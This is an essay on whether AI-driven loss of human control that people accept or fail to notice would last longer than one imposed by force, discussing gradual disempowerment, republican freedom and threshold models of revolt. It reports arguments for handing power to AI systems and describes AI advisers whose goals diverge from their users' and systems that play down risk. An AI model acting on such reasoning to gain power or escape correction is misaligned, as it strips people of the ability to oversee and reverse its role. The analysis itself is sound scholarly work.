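# Whether a Loss of Human Control That People Accept or Fail to Notice Lasts Longer Than One Imposed by Force

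## The claim and where it comes from

Researchers who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether people could lose control of their society and whether they could ever regain it. This could happen without violence. In a prosperous country, for example, AI systems might draft the laws, set interest rates, divide up the hospital budget and decide where the police patrol. Elections would still take place on schedule, but the winners would follow the systems' advice, because it is usually good and because nobody left in the ministries could work out an alternative. Incomes would rise, most people would be content, and many could not name any important power that had passed from people to AI systems.

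The people of that country have experienced disempowerment, which is a group's loss of the ability to influence the decisions and institutions that shape its future, whether or not its members are well off. Disempowerment is coerced when most of the people affected know about the loss and oppose it, and force or the threat of force keeps it in place. It is endorsed when most of them know about it and prefer it to the alternatives they can see. It is unnoticed when most of them do not perceive it, so they neither approve of it nor oppose it. The imagined country's disempowerment is partly endorsed and partly unnoticed.

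The durability thesis is the claim that people are less likely to reverse endorsed or unnoticed disempowerment than coerced disempowerment, roughly because people don't organise to undo something they don't mind. The claim is comparative and fairly modest. Even if it is true, accepted disempowerment might end, and coerced disempowerment might last for centuries. An accepted arrangement might also last for reasons unrelated to acceptance, such as wealth or the absence of foreign enemies, so a fair test has to hold those factors equal.

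### Losing control without a seizure of power

Much of the writing on AI risk concerns an AI system, or a group of people using one, suddenly seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output, so people supply most of the work and most of the demand. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

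AI that does the work better or more cheaply would gradually remove the dependence on people, even if no AI system plots against anyone. Employers and governments that hand over tasks to AI gain an advantage over those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to attend to its citizens, much as governments funded by oil revenue already do. Companies that profit from automation can spend the proceeds on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which speeds up further automation.

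Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep considerable wealth and purchasing power, but their share of influence shrinks. Crime may fall, public services may improve, and citizens may still vote, although the important decisions no longer depend on them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is nominally rich, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

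The durability thesis is mainly about the relative form, since people who cannot afford food tend to notice and to mind. But the relative form may not be stable. The same pressures that produce it could push a society into the absolute form, in which case contentment would do permanent damage even if it lasted only until people had lost the means to take back control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes the scenario behind the thesis but only partly argues for the thesis itself. It says that prosperity could mask the shift in power. But its main answer to the objection that people would notice and coordinate to stop the process is that pressure in one system spills over into the others and defeats piecemeal resistance. It also says that police and surveillance run by AI could stop a protest before it gathered strength. Neither mechanism requires people to be happy with the result, and the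 second relies on force held in reserve.

### A dystopia that people want

The philosopher Toby Ord counts the kind of loss of control that people accept among the worst things that could happen to humanity. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) describes an existential catastrophe as one in which humanity loses its potential by "getting locked into a bad set of futures". Extinction would do this, as would an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

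According to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them.

- **Undesired dystopia.** Nobody wants it. The essayist Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anybody who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system and every citizen upholds it, because no one can safely stop first.
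- **Enforced dystopia.** Some want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, on a local scale, arguably in North Korea.
- **Desired dystopia.** Most want it. The entry's example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: people hand over more and more activity to digital minds until the world is busy and productive and contains no conscious being at all.

Endorsed disempowerment may belong to the desired kind. Unnoticed disempowerment fits the scheme less well, since people can hardly want or reject an arrangement they do not know about. The electric-shock society is a reason for caution about the durability thesis, because it shows that a state of affairs can last even when no tyrant imposes it and the people living under it do not approve of it.

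Ord counts such worlds as catastrophes because of the potential they forfeit, which their inhabitants' approval does not restore. But his description requires a world to be both locked in and nearly worthless, and the durability thesis bears only on the first requirement. Whether a rich, contented society without control over its future counts as nearly worthless depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum entry notes that on classical utilitarianism, even a world in which everyone permanently lived like the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, because most of the value it could have achieved would go unrealised. Many readers will find that hard to accept. Kulveit and colleagues take a position close to Ord's. They hold that people who could no longer direct resources towards ends of their own choosing would have lost something enormous, even if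 their standard of living never fell.

### Custom, opinion and the love of servitude

The idea that subjects help keep themselves in subjection is much older than AI. Étienne de La Boétie, in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a law student in France around 1550, asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". His first answer was custom. He compared people to horses, which bite the bit at first and later learn to enjoy the harness. People get used to servitude by telling themselves that their fathers lived this way and that things have always been so. Those born into servitude don't miss freedom, he argued, just as people raised in darkness would not desire light unless somebody told them about the sun, because "One never pines for what he has never known". On this view, acceptance deepens over time because the generation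 that remembers freedom dies out.

La Boétie thought tyranny depended on custom, but even more on a chain of profit: five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand under those, and perhaps millions in all have a stake in the regime. These people support the tyrant because they are paid, not because they are deceived or enchanted, and somebody else might pay them more. La Boétie also concluded that because the tyrant depends on others, people could bring him down without a fight by refusing to obey. That counts against the durability thesis. People may be less likely to want to end rule that they accept, but they can end it easily once enough of them want to. The thesis holds only if the first effect outweighs the second.

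Two centuries later David Hume turned the puzzle into a general rule in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that the governed always outnumber their governors and so have force on their side, which leaves the governors only opinion to rely on. Fear cannot be the foundation of government, because one man's strength reaches only a little way and he needs followers who obey him for some other reason. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his guard by their beliefs. One such belief is that the existing government brings general benefits and is as good as any other that could easily replace it. Hume thought this belief gave any government great security when it was held by most people or by those who bore the arms.

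Hume's rule supports the thesis but also blurs its distinction between accepted and coerced rule. If he was right, coerced rule also rests on acceptance, though by a smaller group, and the two kinds of rule differ only in whose opinion a government needs. His premise about force also applies only to rulers who have to use human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI could replace the people in the security services, who can refuse orders. A ruler with such forces would need nobody's good opinion, and one of the oldest reasons for thinking coerced rule fragile would no longer hold.

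In the novel *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley (1932) imagined a World State that deliberately produces acceptance, keeping its subjects docile through conditioning in infancy, casual sex and a drug, soma. In a foreword added in 1946, he wrote that government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, and that an efficient totalitarian state would rule over "slaves who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". He thought this would require economic security, better techniques of suggestion, a science for matching individuals to their place in the hierarchy, a harmless substitute for alcohol and, over generations, eugenics. The foreword is about efficiency and stability, and does not compare how long rule by acceptance and rule by force would last.

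He came nearer to that comparison in his letter to Orwell of 21 October 1949, reproduced in full in Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* (2025). Huxley doubted that "the policy of the boot-on-the-face can go on indefinitely" and predicted that the world of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* would turn into something like his own. He expected its rulers to stay in power but give up force because they found it wasteful. Nine years later, in *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) made the full claim. He argued that punishment suppresses unwanted behaviour for a time but leaves the inclination intact, while rewards and manipulation work better in the long run. Under a ruler who had mastered these methods, most people would never think of revolting, and he saw "no good reason why a thoroughly scientific dictatorship should ever be overthrown". He also described a loss of control that people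 fail to notice, in which elections, parliaments and supreme courts would remain and the victims of manipulation would believe themselves free.

Huxley's evidence was thin. He relied on what psychologists of his day had learned about animal behaviour, and he told Orwell that within a generation rulers would discover that infant conditioning and drug-assisted hypnosis were more efficient than clubs and prisons. More than a generation later, governments still use prisons. Huxley also made an exception that later defenders of the thesis tend to leave out. He compared well-fed citizens to the dodo, which gave up flight because it could live without it. When rations shrink, he wrote, they will demand their wings back, only to lose interest once the food returns. His dictatorship therefore lasts only as long as somebody competent keeps the supplies coming, and nobody has that job in the process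 that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Where permanence would have to come from

How much the thesis matters depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI systems surpassed humanity in every respect and acted to keep their position, human attitudes would make little difference, because even a furious population could not reverse the arrangement. The thesis matters more if AI stays near human ability, or exceeds it in some fields and falls short in others. People could then still switch systems off, elect a government that replaces them and train officials to do the work again, though this would cause some disruption. If they never did, something other than overwhelming power would have to explain why.

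Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that this case deserves attention. They write that control can become inadequate even if AI does not surpass people across all cognitive domains, because more limited systems are enough if institutions deploy them widely or connect them to consequential decisions. A long series of individually reasonable handovers could weaken the institutions through which people contest decisions, until people had formal authority but no effective influence. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that having little influence at a given moment does not establish a high probability of losing it for good, so any claim of permanence needs a separate argument.

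The durability thesis is one attempt at that argument, and it can be put in their terms although they do not make the comparison themselves. Let R be the event that a disempowered population regains its influence. For populations that have lost the same amount of influence, to rulers or systems of the same strength, the thesis is that

P(R | endorsed or unnoticed) < P(R | coerced).

A loss of control could also last for other reasons. Competition between firms and between states could keep people from taking control back even if they wanted to, and so could the loss of the skills they would need to manage without AI. A society's failure to regain control would therefore not be enough to confirm the thesis. One would also have to show that its people could have acted, and would have done so if they had noticed the loss or objected to it.

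## Approval, resignation, ignorance and delegation told apart

People who do not protest against a loss of control may approve of it, dislike it but put up with it, or not have noticed it. They may also have delegated a power that they can take back, in which case they have not lost control. Quiet streets and uneventful elections are consistent with all four cases. The durability thesis covers only approval and ignorance, so a fair test must not count resigned people as approving. Otherwise, control that lasts because of police and prisons would be counted as lasting because people accept it.

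### Three questions that sort them

One way to tell the conditions apart is to ask what people would do if one feature of their situation changed and everything else stayed the same. Would they reverse the arrangement if they could do so without effort, risk or loss? Would they try to reverse it if they knew exactly what power they had lost and who or what now held it? Would they try if they knew of another arrangement that works?

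| Condition | If reversal cost nothing | If they were fully informed | If they knew a working alternative | Can they reverse it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Keep it | Keep it | Keep it, unless they approved only for want of anything better | Perhaps, with difficulty |
| Resignation | Reverse it | Put up with it, since they know already | Try to reverse it if they had thought change impossible, but not if the cost is what stops them | Only at a high price, or so they believe |
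| Not noticing | Keep it, since they see nothing to reverse | Unknown until it happens | Keep it, since they are not looking for one | Perhaps, with difficulty |
| Delegation | Keep it | Keep it | Switch if the alternative is better | Yes, by a known procedure |

The three questions concern what people want, so they barely distinguish delegation from approval. The table's last column is necessary because the two differ in what people are able to do.

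The answers also suggest what might end each condition. Resigned people may act as soon as acting becomes less risky, for instance when soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. People who had not noticed their loss may act when they learn of it, though nobody can predict whether they will be angry or indifferent. Neither event gives people who approve a reason to act, but some approve only because they see nothing better within easy reach, a belief that Hume thought kept governments secure. They might change their minds after watching a neighbouring country run its hospitals well without AI.

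Real populations contain a mix of these conditions, and so do individuals. One person may be glad that AI systems set interest rates, resent the ones that direct police patrols and not know that others draft the laws. The questions are therefore best asked about one power at a time.

### The slave, the master and the wife

Philosophers have argued for decades about people who seem content with their own subjection. In 1958, Isaiah Berlin distinguished negative liberty, the absence of obstacles imposed by other people, from positive liberty, which is control over one's own life. Defenders of negative liberty count obstacles to anything a person might want to do, whether or not she wants to do it now. If only obstacles to her present desires counted, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains, a slave could become free by ceasing to want whatever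 her owner forbids, which Berlin compared to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

A perfectly contented slave would turn down release even if it were free and she knew what life outside was like and how to earn a living there. Her answers to the questions place her under approval, but that doesn't make her free, because the questions sort people's attitudes to their condition and don't measure the condition itself. Disempowerment is defined by what people are able to influence and, like negative liberty, does not depend on what they want.

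Her contentment may also be suspect because of how she came by it. John Christman holds that positive liberty depends on how people form their desires, regardless of what they desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a Muslim woman wants to follow the fundamentalist doctrines of her family and community. On Christman's account, she is free if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them and weighed them rationally. She is unfree if indoctrination, manipulation or deceit produced her wish to conform. The information question does not always reveal this difference, because a slave whose owners raised her to love her position may still love it after learning every relevant fact. The same difficulty arises with adaptive preferences, which people form by lowering their wants to fit the options they have.

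Berlin worried more about the opposite mistake, in which someone claims to know what people would want if they were wiser. That person can use the claim to ignore what people do want, and even to oppress them in the name of their real selves. Anyone who tells a contented population that deep down it hates its AI systems risks making this mistake. It is safer to say that the population has lost influence, because an observer can check that without a theory of what people truly want.

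Philip Pettit defends republicanism, the view that freedom is the absence of domination. Berlin wanted every door to be open, and Pettit (2011), in *The instability of freedom as noninterference*, argues that there must also be no powerful doorkeeper who could close one. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes Pettit's 1997 definition: one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holder to take account of the interests and opinions of the people it affects.

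A kindly master who never interferes with his slave still dominates her, because he could interfere. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) illustrates this with a bridled horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The slave may approve of her position, or she may act cheerful because she fears annoying her master. Asking whether she would still accept her position if she could safely object would separate the two cases. In neither case has she delegated anything, because she cannot withdraw the master's power.

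The deferential wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill described in 1973, is harder to classify. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, ranks any she has below his, and is glad and proud to serve him. Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, examines a version of the case in which she defers without being threatened or short of options. This wife would keep deferring even if she could stop without losing anything. Garnett adds that many, probably most, real women who commit to unequal relationships do so because social norms have left them with nothing better. A woman who grudgingly accepts the role as her only route to material security would stop if she could do so without losing anything, although the two households might look identical to a neighbour.

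In the pure case the husband may have no power to coerce his wife, so Pettit's definition does not apply, and she could start making up her own mind tomorrow. She still does not seem to have delegated her decisions to him, though she would count as having done so if reversibility were the only test. Garnett's analysis helps to explain why. The wife treats the fact that her husband wants something, whatever it is, as a weighty reason for doing it. If he had wanted different guests, she would have thought it just as important to invite those. She has no standard of her own by which he could disappoint her, so she never has a reason to take a decision back.

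Garnett contrasts her with a woman who has wanted a grand house, Chanel clothes and charity dinners since her youth, and carefully chose a husband with the same tastes. She too seems to obey him, but if he proposed a new life in a beach hut in Bermuda, she would look for another husband.

The contrast suggests that delegation requires an independent idea of what one wants done, as well as the power to take decisions back. A society might keep every legal power over its AI systems and still resemble the deferential wife if its citizens came to want whatever the systems recommended. This would be hard to detect because, as Garnett points out, people often hide deference, even from themselves, by finding other reasons for what they do. The best evidence comes from watching someone over time. A person is probably deferring if they always find a good reason to do what the other party wants and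 are unmoved by criticism of that reason.

### The doctor and the central bank

A patient who takes whatever a doctor prescribes may also seem to defer as the wife does. Garnett argues that the patient normally relies on the doctor's judgement of what is best for him, not on what she wants him to do. Suppose she recommends medicine X and is then called away from her computer. The patient reads on the screen that she has a grudge against him, wants him to take X because it will hurt him, and thinks Y is the best treatment. If he still trusts her expertise, he will take Y.

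A patient with an honest doctor has delegated, because he can refuse the medicine or ask somebody else. A patient whose doctor bears a grudge, and who never sees her screen, does not know what power she is using over him or why. Both patients feel equally well looked after, and we can tell them apart only by asking the information question. People who take advice from an AI system are in a similar position. While its goals match theirs, it would give the same advice whether it followed its judgement of their interests or its own goals. If the goals diverged, people would need something like a look at the doctor's screen to find out.

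Suppose a parliament gives a central bank the power to set interest rates. Parliament tells the bank to keep inflation low, appoints its governors and keeps the right to change the law. Most voters don't know how the bank reaches its decisions, but they have still delegated. According to Pettit, as Sparrow quotes him, interference is not arbitrary if "we can more or less effectively contest the decision", and voters can do that through parliament. They still have this power even if they have forgotten about it, so their inattention does not amount to unnoticed disempowerment.

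The arrangement could turn into a loss of control in at least two ways. Twenty governments might write the bank's mandate into a treaty that they could amend only unanimously, so each parliament's right to withdraw would be mostly formal. Or every official and academic outside the bank who understood monetary policy might retire over thirty years without a successor. Parliament could still dismiss the governors, but it could no longer judge whether it should, or find anyone else to do their job. This could happen without any change in the law or any decision to give up the power. Delegation to AI systems could become a loss of control through the same loss of expertise, and because the formal procedure for withdrawal would survive, people might go on believing that they could use it.

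### Whether an endorsed loss is a loss

Hill (2012), in *Servility and self-respect*, opens with a puzzle about such cases. Servility seems morally defective, yet if servile people sacrifice only their own interests, nobody else seems to have a right to complain. This defence is weaker for a whole society than for a marriage, because a majority that hands control to AI systems also gives away the influence of the minority who objected and of children too young to have a say.

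Republican philosophers argue more generally that approval does not remove domination, and Sparrow applies this argument to AI. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Many researchers have since asked how to ensure that a superintelligent system, one that far exceeds people in almost every field, would be friendly to them. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded completely, people would be unfree, because the system would still be a dictator, however benevolent.

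Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly AI would consult people and carry out their wishes. On the republican view, a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if the government must justify itself to them and they can check it when they are not convinced, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence could by assumption defeat any attempt to overthrow it. People would be unfree even if the AI were certain never to want to harm them, because it still could if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Fixing its motives permanently would also preserve any mistake in its idea of what people's interests are.

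This argument depends on the assumption that AI systems are too capable for people to overrule. If people can overrule them, relying on them need not amount to domination, and whether it does depends on whether people keep the means to contest what the systems do. Sparrow also uses a test of Pettit's: free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery, whereas people living under a superintelligence would have a strong incentive to pander to it. The test has limited value here because it assumes that people know where they stand, and those who had not noticed their disempowerment would pass it easily.

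Luck replies that if Sparrow's argument were sound, it would also show that people should not want God to exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. Anyone who thinks a perfectly good God would be welcome must therefore reject one of the premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy every rival civilisation in the galaxy. If a friendly AI had the power to stop this, humanity would be less free but the outcome would be much better. He concludes that people should want only as much freedom as is compatible with domination for the right reasons, and he compares such domination to the power good parents have over their children.

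Luck thus concedes that such an AI would dominate people and disputes only how bad that would be. He isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. The comparison with parents also leaves out a difference in how long the power lasts. Parental power normally ends at a foreseeable time, when children grow up, but nothing in Luck's account ends the AI's power.

On theories that equate a person's welfare with getting what she wants, how much a satisfied population has lost depends on which preferences count. Garnett notes that even preference-based accounts of people's interests always idealise or restrict those preferences. If the preferences that count are the ones people would have with full information, a population that knowingly approves of its disempowerment may have lost almost nothing, while one that has not noticed it may have lost a great deal. The loss in the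 second case depends on what people would want if they knew, which they cannot say until someone tells them.

### Two arguments for letting go

Matthew Barnett made a case for accepting human decline in January 2025, in an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that hardly anyone regards this as a disaster. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, because the economy was growing, and most other people gained. He argued that people might likewise prosper by trading with AI systems that have different goals and slowly become more powerful than humans. AI systems might also be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, and he argued that the line between biological and silicon minds is arbitrary from an impartial point of view. Barnett thinks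 people should let AI systems pursue their own aims, as parents do with their children as they grow up, provided that this happens peacefully and lawfully.

The argument does not depend on people's approval. Its strength depends partly on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody knows. Ian Turner, another participant, made the more practical objection that if machines can do almost everything better than people, it is unclear what people would have to trade. Barnett answered that people would own land, businesses and investments, and could live on them as retired people do. He said the law would protect them as it protects each individual today, even though the rest of society could easily overpower any one person.

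Turner wasn't persuaded that the law would hold. He argued that chimpanzees and dolphins could not have set up a legal system to keep people out of their habitats, and that if AI systems manage capital better than people do, they will eventually own all of it. Barnett's analogies do seem weakest here. Workers respect the savings of retired people partly because they expect to retire themselves, and everyone who upholds the law against theft could be a victim of theft. AI systems with no such stake in human property rights would need another reason to respect them.

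In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, Tom Davidson objects to the assumption that giving decisions to AI is bad in itself. He argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what people want, could do better on every count and might even increase people's effective control over their situation. He thinks refusing to hand over power to such systems could be a grave mistake, and that people may one day think of human decision-making as they now think of letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He judges decisions by whether they are good for people and are what people would have wanted, regardless of who makes them.

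If the systems are aligned and people can still withdraw the systems' powers, this is delegation, and a republican need not object. Sparrow's argument applies if people cannot withdraw those powers, however good the decisions are. It also matters whose wishes the systems follow. Davidson thinks that if alignment succeeds, power is much more likely to end up with a few company owners and officials than to be lost by everyone. An AI that served those few perfectly would increase their control and might leave everyone else with none.

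Davidson also argues that society can deal with gradual problems as they emerge, because by then it will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. The durability thesis directly challenges this, since people must notice a problem and mind it before they respond. He expects that if everyone became absolutely disempowered, they would all have an extremely strong incentive to fix the problem. But that incentive would be strongest once people had lost most of the means to act on it. He also sketches a scenario in which people come to prefer AI systems that play down the risk, which would weaken the incentive earlier, while they could still act.

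### Value and durability

A republican and a preference theorist could agree about who makes the decisions in a contented society, whether anyone could stop them and how long the arrangement will last, and still disagree about whether its people have lost anything important. So could Sparrow and Luck. These disputes are about value, so evidence about how long regimes last would not settle them. Testing the durability thesis doesn't require settling them either, because the thesis makes no claim about value.

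Turner's objections to Barnett, by contrast, are about facts. He doubted that people could keep their place in a flourishing civilisation of people and AI systems, though he did not deny that it would be good. The dispute over Davidson's advice to wait is also about facts, namely whether people would notice a decline in time and still be able to reverse it.

The durability thesis can be true even if the arrangement that lasts is a good one. In Barnett's example, the aristocracy never regained its former power, and few people regret that. Good results would make the thesis more likely to hold, because people have less reason to end an arrangement that serves them well when they learn how it works. Even so, someone who agrees with Barnett or Davidson that people should hand over power to AI systems has a reason to keep the handover reversible, because they could be wrong about what the systems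 will do with that power.

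## Why acceptance might make a loss of control last

The argument for the durability thesis has four premises.

1. People who have lost control regain it only if enough of them want it back, know that they have lost it and can act together.
2. Coercion blocks action but leaves the wish for control intact.
3. Endorsement removes the wish, and ignorance removes the knowledge.
4. No other cause of reversal makes up the difference.

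It follows that disempowerment tends to last longer when people endorse it or don't notice it than when they are coerced into it. People who meet all the conditions in premise 1 form a group that supports reversing it, and on this argument a coerced population is closer to having such a group than a contented or unaware population is.

Premises 1 to 3 do not by themselves show why a loss of control that people accept or fail to notice should last longer than one imposed by force. A coerced population cannot act together, a contented one has no wish to, and an ignorant one does not know that it has a reason to. Each lacks one condition for acting, and if these conditions were equally hard to restore, all three populations would be equally stuck. The argument must therefore also assume that people recover the ability to act more quickly or more often than they recover the wish. That seems plausible,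 because an army can lose a war or refuse an order, and a frightened population may find within a week that it can safely go out on the streets, while what people want from their government usually takes years to change. Knowledge is more like ability, since one leaked document might restore it overnight. Unnoticed disempowerment may therefore be less durable than endorsed disempowerment.

Premise 4 covers everything else that could end a loss of control, such as an invasion, an economic collapse, a quarrel among the rulers or a breakdown of the AI systems. The premise fails only if some cause of reversal is much more common where people accept their situation. An earthquake that wrecked the data centres would be as likely in a contented society as in a frightened one, so it wouldn't affect the comparison.

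### Belief in the right to rule

Hume thought that every government rests on opinion. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922) wrote in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* that officials and soldiers may obey a ruler out of habit, affection or shared ideals, or for material gain. He thought that material interest alone made a relatively unstable bond, and that even all these motives together were not a reliable enough basis for rule. Normally people also believe in the ruler's legitimacy, meaning his right to give orders. Weber called it "an induction from experience" that no rulers willingly do without this belief, and that all of them try to cultivate it.

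A likely reason is that people who think their ruler is entitled to obedience will put up with some bad decisions, while people who obey for advantage reconsider whenever the rewards or risks change. Gerschewski's *Legitimacy in Autocracies* uses a similar distinction, drawn by the political scientist David Easton, to compare kinds of support for a regime. Specific support is short-term and depends on results, while diffuse support is a store of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. A population that gave its AI systems only specific support might turn against them after one bad harvest or a banking crisis.

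Defenders of the durability thesis also want to claim that legitimacy is a steadier basis for obedience than fear. Weber does not list fear among the motives in this passage, but his reasoning extends to it fairly easily. Someone who obeys out of fear is also calculating, but to avoid a penalty rather than gain a reward, and has no reason to keep obeying once no one enforces the penalty.

Weber's account gives the thesis only limited support. He was concerned above all with the ruler's own staff, and he observed that a ruler whose guards share his interests and whose subjects are helpless can drop even the pretence of legitimacy. Some kinds of legitimacy are also easily lost. Weber distinguished authority based on legal rules, on tradition and on charisma, meaning the exceptional powers that followers see in a leader. Charismatic leaders are likely to lose their authority if they keep failing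 to benefit their followers. In China, he wrote, floods and droughts forced the emperor to do public penance and could even force him to abdicate. If people accepted rule by AI systems because they seemed to work wonders, a run of failures might end that acceptance in the same way. Acceptance based on law or long custom would probably survive more failures.

Acceptance also saves a government money. Gerschewski describes researchers on autocracy who argue that repression is expensive in the long run and provokes further protest, so rulers who want to last must also seek popular support. A government that people accept needs fewer guards, informers and censors, and can spend the savings on pensions or hospitals, which may win it more support. These savings make accepted rule last longer than coerced rule only to the extent that the cost of repression brings coerced rule down. If AI made surveillance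 cheap, a coercive government would save money too, and accepted rule would lose much of this advantage.

### Why a quiet population may be close to revolt

Fear also creates a problem for the ruler because frightened people hide what they think. A simple model of crowds helps explain why this matters. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), studies decisions whose drawbacks and benefits depend on how many other people make the same choice. His main example is a riot. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, because the police are less likely to arrest any one rioter. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. Instigators have a threshold of zero, and Granovetter assigns a threshold of 100% to people who would never join.

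Mark Granovetter's "Threshold Models of Collective Behavior" describes 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the instigator breaks a window and nobody follows. A newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

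The model has a compact mathematical form. Let r(t) be the proportion of the crowd that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the proportion whose thresholds are x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the crowd stops growing when it reaches a size at which F(r) = r. The outcome depends on the whole distribution of thresholds, so the average can be a poor guide to it. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does. A threshold also combines desire with danger, which means that a timid radical and a bold moderate may have the same one.

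In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) distinguished the preference someone expresses in public from the private preference they would express in a secret ballot. Stating one preference while holding another is called preference falsification. In Kuran's model, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments they expect from others against the discomfort of betraying their own views. They ignore the benefits of a better government because one person's support makes almost no difference to whether it comes about. Hunger or anger alone therefore does not produce a revolt, so premise 1 is right to require more than a wish.

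The discomfort matters for premise 2. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Kuran said that people dislike falsifying their preferences and that the burden of doing so varies from person to person. A coerced population lives with this burden every day and has a reason to stop pretending as soon as it is safe. People who approve of their government can praise it without pretending, so they have no such reason to stop when protest becomes less dangerous.

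Iran before the 1979 revolution shows how well preference falsification can hide what people think. In September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy ended, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. A few years earlier, most politically important Iranians had hurried to join a new party founded by the Shah, but later accounts showed that many of them privately resented having to join. Kuran thinks the Shah helped start his own downfall when he gave the press more freedom and opened some military trials to the public, partly to forestall pressure from US President Jimmy Carter over human rights. Critics could then speak more openly, and each one who did gave others a reason to think that opposition was safe.

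Kuran also proposed a measure of how explosive such a situation is, called revolutionary potential. It equals the shift in public opinion that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected support for the opposition needed to start one, both expressed as a fraction of the largest possible shift. In one of his examples, nobody opposes the government in public, but everybody eventually would if people came to expect more than 20% to do so, so the potential is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In another, no jump in expectations could start a revolution, so the potential is 0. An observer would see a unanimous and peaceful population in both cases.

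Kuran's theory partly assumes premise 2, because he treats private preferences as given when he works out what people will do in public. But pretending may change those preferences. Gerschewski cites Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, where people acted as if they revered their leader and, over time, developed a habit of obedience by doing so. To the extent that this happens, coerced disempowerment becomes more like acceptance, which weakens the contrast the thesis depends on.

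Threshold models also largely leave out organisation. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, points out that they treat political conflict as an assurance game, in which people will act if they know others will, and can solve the problem if information is easy enough to get. Yet premise 1 requires people to act together, and someone usually has to call the meeting and choose a demand. Kuran gives leaders a larger role. They can expose hidden discontent, change what people privately want and make joining the opposition more rewarding. Leaders of a coerced population can achieve a great deal by exposing discontent that already exists. In a contented population they would first have to create it, and Kuran thinks many generations of revolutionary leaders may come and go before society is ready for them.

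### Ten people under an AI administration

Suppose that AI systems govern ten people, a group small enough for us to compare the kinds of disempowerment by hand. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be protesting before he or she joins.

Suppose first that all ten want their power back but fear the police, and that each has a different threshold, from 1 to 10. Nobody has a threshold of 0, so nobody protests. Then the police suffer a setback, and each threshold falls by one. The person whose threshold is now 0 protests alone, the next person joins, and so on until all ten are protesting.

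Now suppose that seven of the ten people approve of the AI administration and would not join a protest of any size. The other three dislike it and have thresholds of 1, 2 and 3. The same setback lowers their thresholds to 0, 1 and 2, so all three protest, but nobody else joins them.

Finally, suppose nobody knows that the AI systems are in charge, because the ministers still sign everything. Weakening the police changes nothing, since nobody knows of anything to protest about. Then there is a disclosure, an event that makes the loss of control widely known. The ten people now have thresholds of 0 to 9, so all of them protest.

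| Condition | Thresholds at first | Event | Thresholds afterwards | Number protesting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 1 to 10 | The police grow weaker | 0 to 9 | 10 |
| Endorsed by seven | 1, 2 and 3; seven never join | The police grow weaker | 0, 1 and 2; seven never join | 3 |
| Unnoticed | None, as nobody sees a loss | Disclosure | 0 to 9 | 10 |

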